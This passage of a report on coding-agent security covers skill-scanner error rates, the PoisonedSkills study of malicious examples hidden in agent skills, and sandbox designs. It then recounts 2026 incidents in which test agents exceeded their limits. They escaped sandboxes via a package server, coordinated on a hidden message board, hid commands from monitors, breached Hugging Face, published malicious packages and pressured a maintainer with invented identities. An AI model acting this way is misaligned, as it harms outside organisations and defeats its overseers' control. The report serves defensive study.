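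Even skill-vetter, the scanner with the best result, would block mostly harmless skills if a marketplace used it. The two audits in the previous section found about 2% of skills to be malicious. At that rate, 1,000 skills would include 20 malicious ones, and skill-vetter would catch about 19 of them. It would also block about 62 of the 980 harmless skills, so fewer than one in four blocked skills would be malicious. Other scanners flag far more skills; NVIDIA's skillspector, for example, advises against installing 45.8% of those on ClawHub, according to Yang, Ying and colleagues.

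Results also vary widely between tests. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) all report figures for Cisco's skill scanner, which Yang, Ying and colleagues tested too.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | Rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
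| Yang, Ying and colleagues | Rules and a language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local behavioural analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

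The results vary partly because the studies used different settings. Yang, Ying and colleagues counted only findings the scanner rated high or critical, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted any alert when it tested the scanner without a language model. The choice of skills matters at least as much. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, caught 87.9% of 703 malicious skills from the wild but only 21.6% of their full set, which added thousands of generated attacks. Most of the real samples contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, which antivirus engines recognise, and two accounts had published 81% of them. After removing duplicates from this collection, Yang, Ying and colleagues had 193 skills left and confirmed only 148 as malicious.

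A developer's own test can be especially misleading. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which introduced the scanner SkillFortify, reports that the scanner caught 92.6% of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The harmless skills were generated for the test, and the paper acknowledges that real ones would be harder. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillFortify caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of harmless ones, so it was about twice as likely to flag a harmless skill as a malicious one.

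Yang, Ying and colleagues also examined why scanners fail. The largest group of false alarms (36%) concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal way to log in. When scanners that use a language model missed a malicious skill, in most cases they had found the malicious part but rated it too low or dismissed it. Skill-vetter often accepted hostile instructions because the skill's folder contained no code to carry them out, even though the agent reading them could carry them out itself.

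These mistakes can be partly corrected. After the researchers revised skill-vetter's instructions, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9. But on a benchmark they had not used before, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills with the original instructions and 114 with the revised ones. Verdicts can also change between identical runs. Over three such runs on one collection of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them, so an attacker could resubmit a rejected skill unchanged and might get it accepted.

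Using several scanners doesn't reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found that they often flagged different skills. Guo and colleagues combined software scanners with prompt-injection detectors. Blocking a skill when either tool flagged it caught nearly all attacks but often blocked most harmless skills too, while blocking it only when both did usually missed most attacks.

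Running a skill may be a better test than reading it. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that runs each skill in an artificial environment with bait. The scanner checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. Its developers report that it catches nearly all harmful skills with few false alarms, but so far these are their own results. A skill that waits for outside instructions, like Air Security's, could still appear harmless during the test.

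### The PoisonedSkills experiment

If a malicious skill passes the scanner, the model may still refuse to follow it, or the harness may block the action. In April 2026, Qu, Deng and colleagues measured both defences in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, using a system they call PoisonedSkills. They hid malicious lines in the example code and configuration templates in a skill's documentation. A coding agent tends to treat such examples as the correct way to do a task, so it may copy the harmful line into its own code and run it without an explicit instruction to do so.

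The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 produce variations until they had 1,070. These covered 15 kinds of attack, and nearly half tampered with where software comes from. The researchers tested all of them on eight combinations of four agent frameworks (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI) and five models. They assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill, and in each trial they gave it a routine request to process a file. A language model classified the results, and two security experts checked a random tenth of them and largely agreed.

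| Framework and model | Refused | Wrote harmful code only | Ran it | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
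| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

Qu and colleagues report "bypass rates" of 11.6% to 33.5%, which count a skill whether the agent ran its harmful code or only wrote it. The share that ran is the better measure of immediate damage, though code the agent only wrote may run later. The rates also count technical errors as failed attacks. This lowers them most for Codex and for MiniMax on OpenHands, where over 60% of trials failed for technical reasons. Excluding those trials raises the Codex rate from 11.6% to about 30%.

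With Sonnet on Claude Code, 2.3% of the attacks hidden in examples ran, while plain written orders to perform the harmful action never succeeded. Most of the successful attacks looked like routine setup. One nine-line script, which told Python's installer to also fetch packages from the attacker's server, ran with all three models on Claude Code.

The "refused" column combines refusals by the model with blocks by the framework. To separate them, Qu and colleagues compared the same three models on Claude Code, which has several layers of review, and OpenHands, which relied on the model. With GLM, the share of attacks that ran rose from 2.4% on Claude Code to 27.1% on OpenHands. Of the 290 attacks that ran on OpenHands, 219 had been refused on Claude Code. With Sonnet, only five attacks refused on Claude Code ran on OpenHands, and the researchers conclude that framework safeguards are nearly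 redundant for a well-trained model.

The paper's own table, however, suggests that the framework mattered for Sonnet too, mainly by stopping code from running. The share of attacks that ran with Sonnet rose from 2.3% on Claude Code to 10.7% on the other framework. Most of the additional attacks must be cases in which Sonnet had already written the harmful code on Claude Code but had not run it. But the two frameworks differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which safeguard was responsible.

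The researchers also ran a rule-based scanner, SkillScan, on the 1,070 skills, and it caught 90.7%. Only 27 skills (2.5%) got past both the scanner and a model. They ran the scanner only on malicious skills, so they did not measure false alarms. Only about 1.6% of the skills got past all three models on Claude Code, so it may help to have several models check each skill. But an attacker who knew about such a check could test skills in advance and publish only those that pass.

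Vendors confirmed four problems and fixed two:

- OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that content from a repository is untrusted. All three attacks that had worked in the researchers' report then failed, a very small sample.
- Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a user present, as in automated build systems, so a settings file in the project could approve shell commands in advance. Google confirmed the problem, and Gemini CLI now strips such permissions.
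- Codex's sandbox allowed the agent to write a file that redirected Python's installer to an attacker's registry, because such files are a normal part of a project. OpenAI's bug bounty programme confirmed the report, but Qu and colleagues describe no fix.
- Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's contents as instructions without a separate permission prompt. They describe no fix here either.

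### Malicious first versions and genuine tools

Pins, signatures and digests all compare a component with something people already trust, so they fail if that trust was mistaken from the start. That was the case for most of the malicious servers OX found. A pin would preserve such a server unchanged, a signature would correctly identify its author, and the digest would match at every session. Only a scanner or a careful reviewer could detect the problem, subject to the error rates above.

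A manipulated agent can also misuse a genuine, unchanged tool, and every check on the tool will still pass.

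## How is code run by an agent isolated?

A sandbox can limit the damage from malicious code that nobody has detected. The PDF library in the invoice example might pass every check in the previous section and still contain malicious code that runs as soon as the agent tests its work. Without a sandbox, that code has the same access as the developer who started the agent, including saved passwords, other projects and the company network.

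In *Security of AI Agents*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent with and without a sandbox. Their agent, BashAgent, let OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo run commands in Bash, a standard command-line shell. They gave it 95 malicious tasks, and the model wrote attacking commands for 90 of them. On an unprotected machine, the attacks worked for 76 of the 95 tasks (80%). Attacks on confidential data succeeded most often (24 of 25 tasks) and attacks on the machine's availability least often (22 of 35). In a suitably configured Docker container, none of the attacks worked. This is a good reason to use a sandbox, but it doesn't show how strong a container is, because the paper gives few details of the sandbox's configuration and reports no attempts to break out of the container.

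Newer models refused many more attacks in the PoisonedSkills experiment, but they can still follow a harmful instruction that looks routine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a prompt-injection filter would have had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in a case like this.

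### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls a program's access to files, memory and network connections. To open a file, for example, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles these requests.

The lightest kind of isolation runs the program as an ordinary process on the host's kernel and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock restricts which files a process can use. Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the machine, where some folders are missing or read-only and the network may be absent. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a written policy on what a process may do. These tools are often used together. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux sandbox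 for Codex that used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp. The file policy can be very short. In the simplified Linux version in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), one rule makes the whole disk read-only and a second makes the project folder writable.

A container uses many of the same kernel features but also has its own files, so the program inside normally doesn't see the host's disk. It still shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine, so one exploitable kernel flaw could expose all of them. Configuration mistakes can have the same effect even without a kernel flaw. For instance, Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed code access to Docker's control socket effectively gives it access to the host. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for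 Container Sandbox Escape* that leading models reliably escaped test containers with common configuration mistakes. One 2026 model has since saturated their benchmark.

gVisor puts another layer in between. It is a program that handles most system calls itself, outside the host's kernel, and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor gains control of a process that is itself restricted, and usually needs another flaw to reach the host. The extra layer slows down system calls, so a test suite that opens thousands of small files suffers more than one that mostly does arithmetic. *SandboxEval* gives an example close to the invoice task, in which *SandboxEval* (2025) reports that researchers used gVisor to run untrusted programs against unit tests.

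A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between machines, separates it from the host. Sandboxed code can take over that kernel and still be inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, an attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices it provides. Amazon's Firecracker keeps virtual machines small by providing only a few such devices, and they can start in a fraction of a second. Each one still has to boot a kernel and needs its own memory.

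WebAssembly is an instruction format into which developers can compile programs written in many languages. A runtime executes the program, confines it to its own block of memory and lets it reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime supplies. Small programs can start very quickly because no operating system has to boot. But the program usually runs in the same process as the runtime, so a flaw in the runtime could expose everything that process can reach. Existing software also often needs changes. For example, a billing service whose tests start other programs or use a database driver probably wouldn't run as it is.

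| Sandbox | Still shared with the host | What one serious flaw could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel and any files left visible | The whole machine | Little delay, but policies that differ by system |
| Container | Kernel | The host and its other containers | Starting the container and maintaining its files |
| gVisor | Kernel, through a limited set of calls | gVisor's own restricted process | Slower system calls and some incompatible software |
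| Firecracker | Hardware and hypervisor | The host, if the flaw is in the hypervisor | Booting a kernel, and memory for each machine |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process | Whatever that process can reach | Adapting the software |

According to Marchand and colleagues, large model providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source and local software relies on Docker for its speed and compatibility. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agents' code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

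Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of three products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions on the developer's machine, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine. Anthropic describes the Claude Code sandbox as low-latency and lists container startup and virtual machine boot as drawbacks of the other two, but gives no times. A harness can reduce the total delay by keeping one virtual machine for a whole task instead of booting a new one for every command.

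Virtual machines have caused other problems. At first, Cowork's entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed to reach other programs on the host. Companies then found that their security tools couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic instead provides a log that administrators retrieve afterwards.

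### What the policy has to cover

Even a strong sandbox needs a policy that specifies what the code may use. Without one, a container may provide little isolation. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of an agent platform that ran Python code in a container with no limits on outgoing connections and minimal filtering of system calls. Data also remained in storage from one container to the next.

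The file policy lists which paths the code may read and which it may write to. The main danger in reading is that the code could obtain credentials or private data. The code can also do harm by writing to a file that another program will later run or take settings from. For example, if it can edit a shell's startup file, the commands it adds will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal. The sandbox also has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks a path, because a link inside the project folder could lead to a file outside it.

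Egress control limits which outside addresses the code may contact. Claude Code's Linux sandbox gives a command no direct network connection. The command can reach only a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and makes connections on its behalf. Before connecting, the proxy checks that the requested host name is on a list of allowed domains. It then looks up the name's address and refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the one where a cloud machine can get its own credentials.

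These checks leave gaps. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name it receives, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different host. Codex also looks up names before allowing them, but OpenAI describes this as a best-effort check, because a hostile name server can change the address between the check and the connection. An allowed site may also accept uploads. If a company allows all of github.com, for example, the code can publish files there under an attacker's account. After an attacker's instructions got Cowork to upload a user's files through Anthropic's own approved address, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything its services can do.

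The file and network policies depend on each other. Code with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and code that can write anywhere may be able to change the settings that restrict its network access.

Resource limits cap the processor time, memory, storage and number of processes that the code can use. They would stop many of the attacks on availability in the BashAgent experiment, and are just as useful against mistakes, such as a test with an infinite loop.

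A harness can also discard the environment after each session or task, which removes any hostile program the code has left behind. But the agent's work has to be moved out of the environment first. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes a system that gives every task its own container and its own copy of the project's code repository. The agent can commit and merge changes freely in its copy, and the developer decides which of them go into the real repository. The developer reviews the result, not every step, though Vyskočil and colleagues admit that hidden malicious changes are hard to spot.

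Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, but the code may need them to log in to a service. A proxy can solve this by adding the credential after the request has left the sandbox. In Claude Code, where this is an optional feature, it works as follows:

1. The harness creates a random placeholder for the session and gives it to the sandboxed command in place of, say, a GitHub token.
2. The command sends a request containing the placeholder.
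3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that its destination may receive the real token.
4. If so, it replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request.

A stolen placeholder is useless anywhere else. But while the code is running, it can still do anything on GitHub that the token permits, so the token should have narrow permissions. Vyskočil and colleagues use a similar vault for the key that connects the agent to its model provider. They note that, oddly, the system has to hide this key from the program that uses it. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a library for connecting to language models, tried to steal such keys.

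### The invoice tests in a sandbox

Suppose the invoice agent runs its tests in a container. The container's policy lets the code read the project folder and the installed programming tools. The code may also write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but not to the agent's instruction files, the harness's settings or scripts that run automatically. It may contact only the company's private package registry. It can use up to four gigabytes of memory and run for up to ten minutes. The credentials for the test server are not in the container, because the second agent holds them.

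The agent runs the test command, and the PDF library turns out to be malicious.

| What the code tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the billing code and load the PDF library | Allowed |
| Write a sample invoice to the temporary folder | Allowed |
| Fetch today's exchange rates for one of the tests | Refused, because the address isn't on the list |
| Search the developer's home folder for cloud credentials | Refused, because the container doesn't include that folder |
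| Replace the project's AGENTS.md file | Refused, because the file is protected |
| Send the billing code to an unfamiliar server | Refused, because the address isn't on the list |
| Start another program that tries the same things | Allowed, but the new program has the same limits |
| Use 20 gigabytes of memory | Stopped at four |
| Change a line of the billing code | Allowed, because the agent has to be able to edit it |
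| Print an instruction to the agent in the test results | Allowed, because the harness returns the results to the model |

The policy stops the library from stealing the credentials or sending the code elsewhere, but it also breaks a legitimate test that needs the exchange-rate service. The developer has to allow access to that service or give the test a saved copy of its reply, and someone under pressure may allow all network access instead.

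The last two rows are more troublesome. The changed line stays in the project after the container is gone, and it may reach the test server with the agent's own work. A stricter policy could make the source code read-only while tests run, since tests seldom need to change it, but that wouldn't help with the printed instruction. The model reads that instruction outside the sandbox and may then use a legitimate tool to do what the library could not, such as emailing the billing code to someone.

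### What Claude Code and Codex do by default

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default. Codex's sandbox is on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a cloud version of Codex, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The table compares the default settings.

| | Claude Code, once the sandbox is on | Codex on the user's machine | Codex cloud |
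|---|---|---|---|
| Readable files | Nearly the whole disk | The whole disk, in Vaughan's simplified policy | Files in the container |
| Writable files | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Files in the container |
| Network | No domains until someone approves them | Off | On during setup, then off |
| Stored secrets | Readable unless the user blocks or masks them | Readable unless the user blocks them | Removed after setup |

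The broad read access on a user's machine is convenient because programs need files from many places, but it includes credential files. Both sandboxes depend on their network limits to keep those credentials from leaving the machine. In the invoice example, malicious code in the PDF library could read the developer's cloud password under either product's defaults. To get the password out, it would need an approved domain that accepts uploads, or a way to put the password into something that leaves the machine later, such as the project's code.

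Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, while local tool servers and hooks run with the user's full access. For example, the sandbox would not restrict the server for the company's ticket system if it ran on the developer's machine. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or a similar boundary to cover these parts too.

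Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. On Windows, it always runs them without one unless the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask to rerun it outside. If the user has told Claude Code always to allow that command, the command reruns without a prompt. Settings in a project's folder can also exempt some commands. A company can close most of these gaps with central settings that stop Claude Code from starting without a sandbox and block attempts to run commands outside it, but an individual developer has to know that these settings exist.

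Codex has fewer gaps of this kind because its defaults are stricter. Commands start with no network access, so installing the PDF library requires approval. But if a user turns the network on, commands can connect to any outside address unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature that limits them to a list of allowed domains. OpenAI doesn't give Codex such open access internally. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

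During setup, Codex's cloud version gives its container network access and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can install the project's dependencies. It removes the secrets and, by default, the network access before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a manipulated agent, but not from a hijacked package whose install script runs during setup.

Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from changing its settings, skills and hooks in the project folder, and Codex does the same for its configuration folders and the project's version history. Neither protects its main instruction file (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex), which agents often have good reason to edit. A malicious library like the one in NVIDIA's demonstration could still leave instructions there.

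### Why approval prompts are a weak substitute

Without a sandbox, a coding agent can ask the user before it runs a command. Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most prompts, and the 93% approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how often users approve harmful commands, which would matter more. Its figures also cover only its own product, where experienced users let commands run automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something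 goes wrong. That works only if the user notices in time, and a command can send a stolen password off the machine in well under a second.

Even an attentive user often can't tell what a command will do. The test command in the invoice example looks the same whether the PDF library is safe or malicious. To judge whether the command is safe, the developer would have to read the library's code before each run. The sandbox limits what the program can do after it starts, regardless of how the command looks.

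Vyskočil and colleagues argue, without measurements, that constantly asking for approval would remove most of the benefit of an agent, and that most developers would eventually allow everything. They also reject lists of allowed and forbidden commands. Agents forbidden to run git, the usual program for managing code versions, have reportedly got round the ban by writing a Python script that does the same thing. Limits on file or network access would apply to both git and the script.

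Sandboxes make permission prompts less frequent, because the harness can let routine commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the same reason for isolating commands, but no figures. Most of the remaining prompts are requests to go beyond the sandbox, so each one deserves more attention. Suppose the invoice tests fail because the sandbox has blocked the PDF library's connection to an unfamiliar server. Claude Code may then ask to run the same test command outside the sandbox, and a developer who approves gives the library full access to the machine.

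## Where did isolation fail in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. No outside attacker was involved. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and the limits around them were missing or too weak. These cases are still good evidence about isolation because a sandbox has to stop a harmful action whatever the reason.

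In tests of this kind, an agent has to break into a practice system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking to measure the most a model can do, so containing the agent depends on the test environment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own container without a direct internet connection. The agents still needed software packages, so the containers could contact Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory fetched the packages from outside for them.

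According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the Artifactory server became the agents' main way out. They exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach outside addresses. On 9 July, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

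Artifactory also connected the agents to one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared an unsanctioned message board on the server. Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents noticed what others were installing. They could then leave messages using only the permissions needed to install a package. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. By pooling their discoveries, they did things that METR says they could not have done alone.

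METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found disguised commands, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs available to its monitors, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

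OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on Artifactory since May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the Artifactory server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in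 hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing system run the agents' code. Isolation failed at Hugging Face too, because code running on machines that handle strangers' files could reach credentials for other systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

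OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this research environment and required virtual machines for high-risk code. It now limits network access at the sandbox and, independently, across the surrounding cluster. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

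The review of other incidents continued into the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. Some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, so removing Artifactory closes only one of the channels agents can use to leave messages.

### Anthropic's open test environments

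OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations from test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so they didn't have to break out of the test environments. Nobody had checked every network path before the tests or monitored the runs as they happened.

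The harm differed between the three cases:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which installed new packages automatically. The package stole credentials from it, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.
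- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The malware scanner case shows why any scanner that runs components to test them needs its own sandbox, with no useful credentials inside.

None of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the attacks. The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter because the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months. The actual delay was longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

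Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures because the models believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Describing a boundary in a prompt therefore can't replace enforcing it, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

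Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, how the environment was configured. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers of its unreleased models to follow new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model itself, with the access keys kept outside it, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

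### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. That boundary held, and no agent tried to break through it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but little limited what they did online. In 10 of the runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

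In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Another agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GitHub had connected runs that were otherwise separate, as an outside service had at OpenAI.

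AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now giving these exercises the detailed network limits its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Testers will also have to justify internet access each time.

### Permitted services and credentials

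The sandbox policy for the invoice tests in the previous section allows connections only to the company's private package registry. OpenAI's setup was similar. An agent that can connect to a service can also reach whatever that service can reach, so the company has to restrict the registry as well as the container. One option is a registry that has no outside connection and holds only packages that a separate process has copied in. An agent that took over this registry would still have no route to the internet. However, the agent has to wait for any package that has not been copied yet.

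The registry should also isolate tasks from each other. If one task can see what another has requested or stored there, two agents can communicate through it, however good their sandboxes are.

Credentials inside a sandbox can also undermine its isolation. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential. Agents used it to run their first message board without exploiting a software flaw, and later exploited one to turn the credential into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential when it rebuilt the server, but removing a credential helps only if the service refuses requests without one. Posting required so few permissions that a new board appeared two days later.

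A proxy that keeps credentials outside the sandbox protects a company's own secrets, but not those that other people have exposed in public. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Only limits on network access could have stopped the agents from finding and using them.

### Configuration errors

Of the incidents described so far, only OpenAI's required previously unknown software flaws. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced theirs to misconfigured test environments with an internet connection. Irregular was also responsible for the misconfiguration in Meta's case, in which the model changed another company's internal systems. An agent can therefore cause serious harm without defeating a sandbox. Because these are only the cases that organisations found and disclosed, they don't show whether configuration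 errors are more common than software flaws.

Configuration also mattered in the Hugging Face attack. The agents used a machine that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open, allowing anyone on the internet to run code on it. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the platform's isolation was never compromised.

AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report from 16 November, describes an October incident in which researchers tried to fix the configuration after their agents had already misbehaved. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark the problems supposedly came from. The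 researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and reconnected. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Blocking one address leaves the rest of the internet open, so a list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones. A harness can also run a simple test of its own configuration. Before the invoice agent starts, for example, it could try to reach an unlisted address from inside the container and stop if the connection succeeds. This would detect an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but not an unknown flaw in a package server.

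### From tests to ordinary deployments

The incidents don't show how often an ordinary agent would attack someone. Most of these agents had instructions to hack something, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An internal OpenAI model, trained for persistence and not intended for release, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

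The tests also left out safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI and Anthropic have checked how some of these safeguards, and newer monitors, would have performed.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against hacking | Would have blocked the three main incidents |
| Anthropic's automatic check on a coding agent's actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's later review of a model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |
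| OpenAI's standard instructions and harness for Codex | Cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the previous rate |
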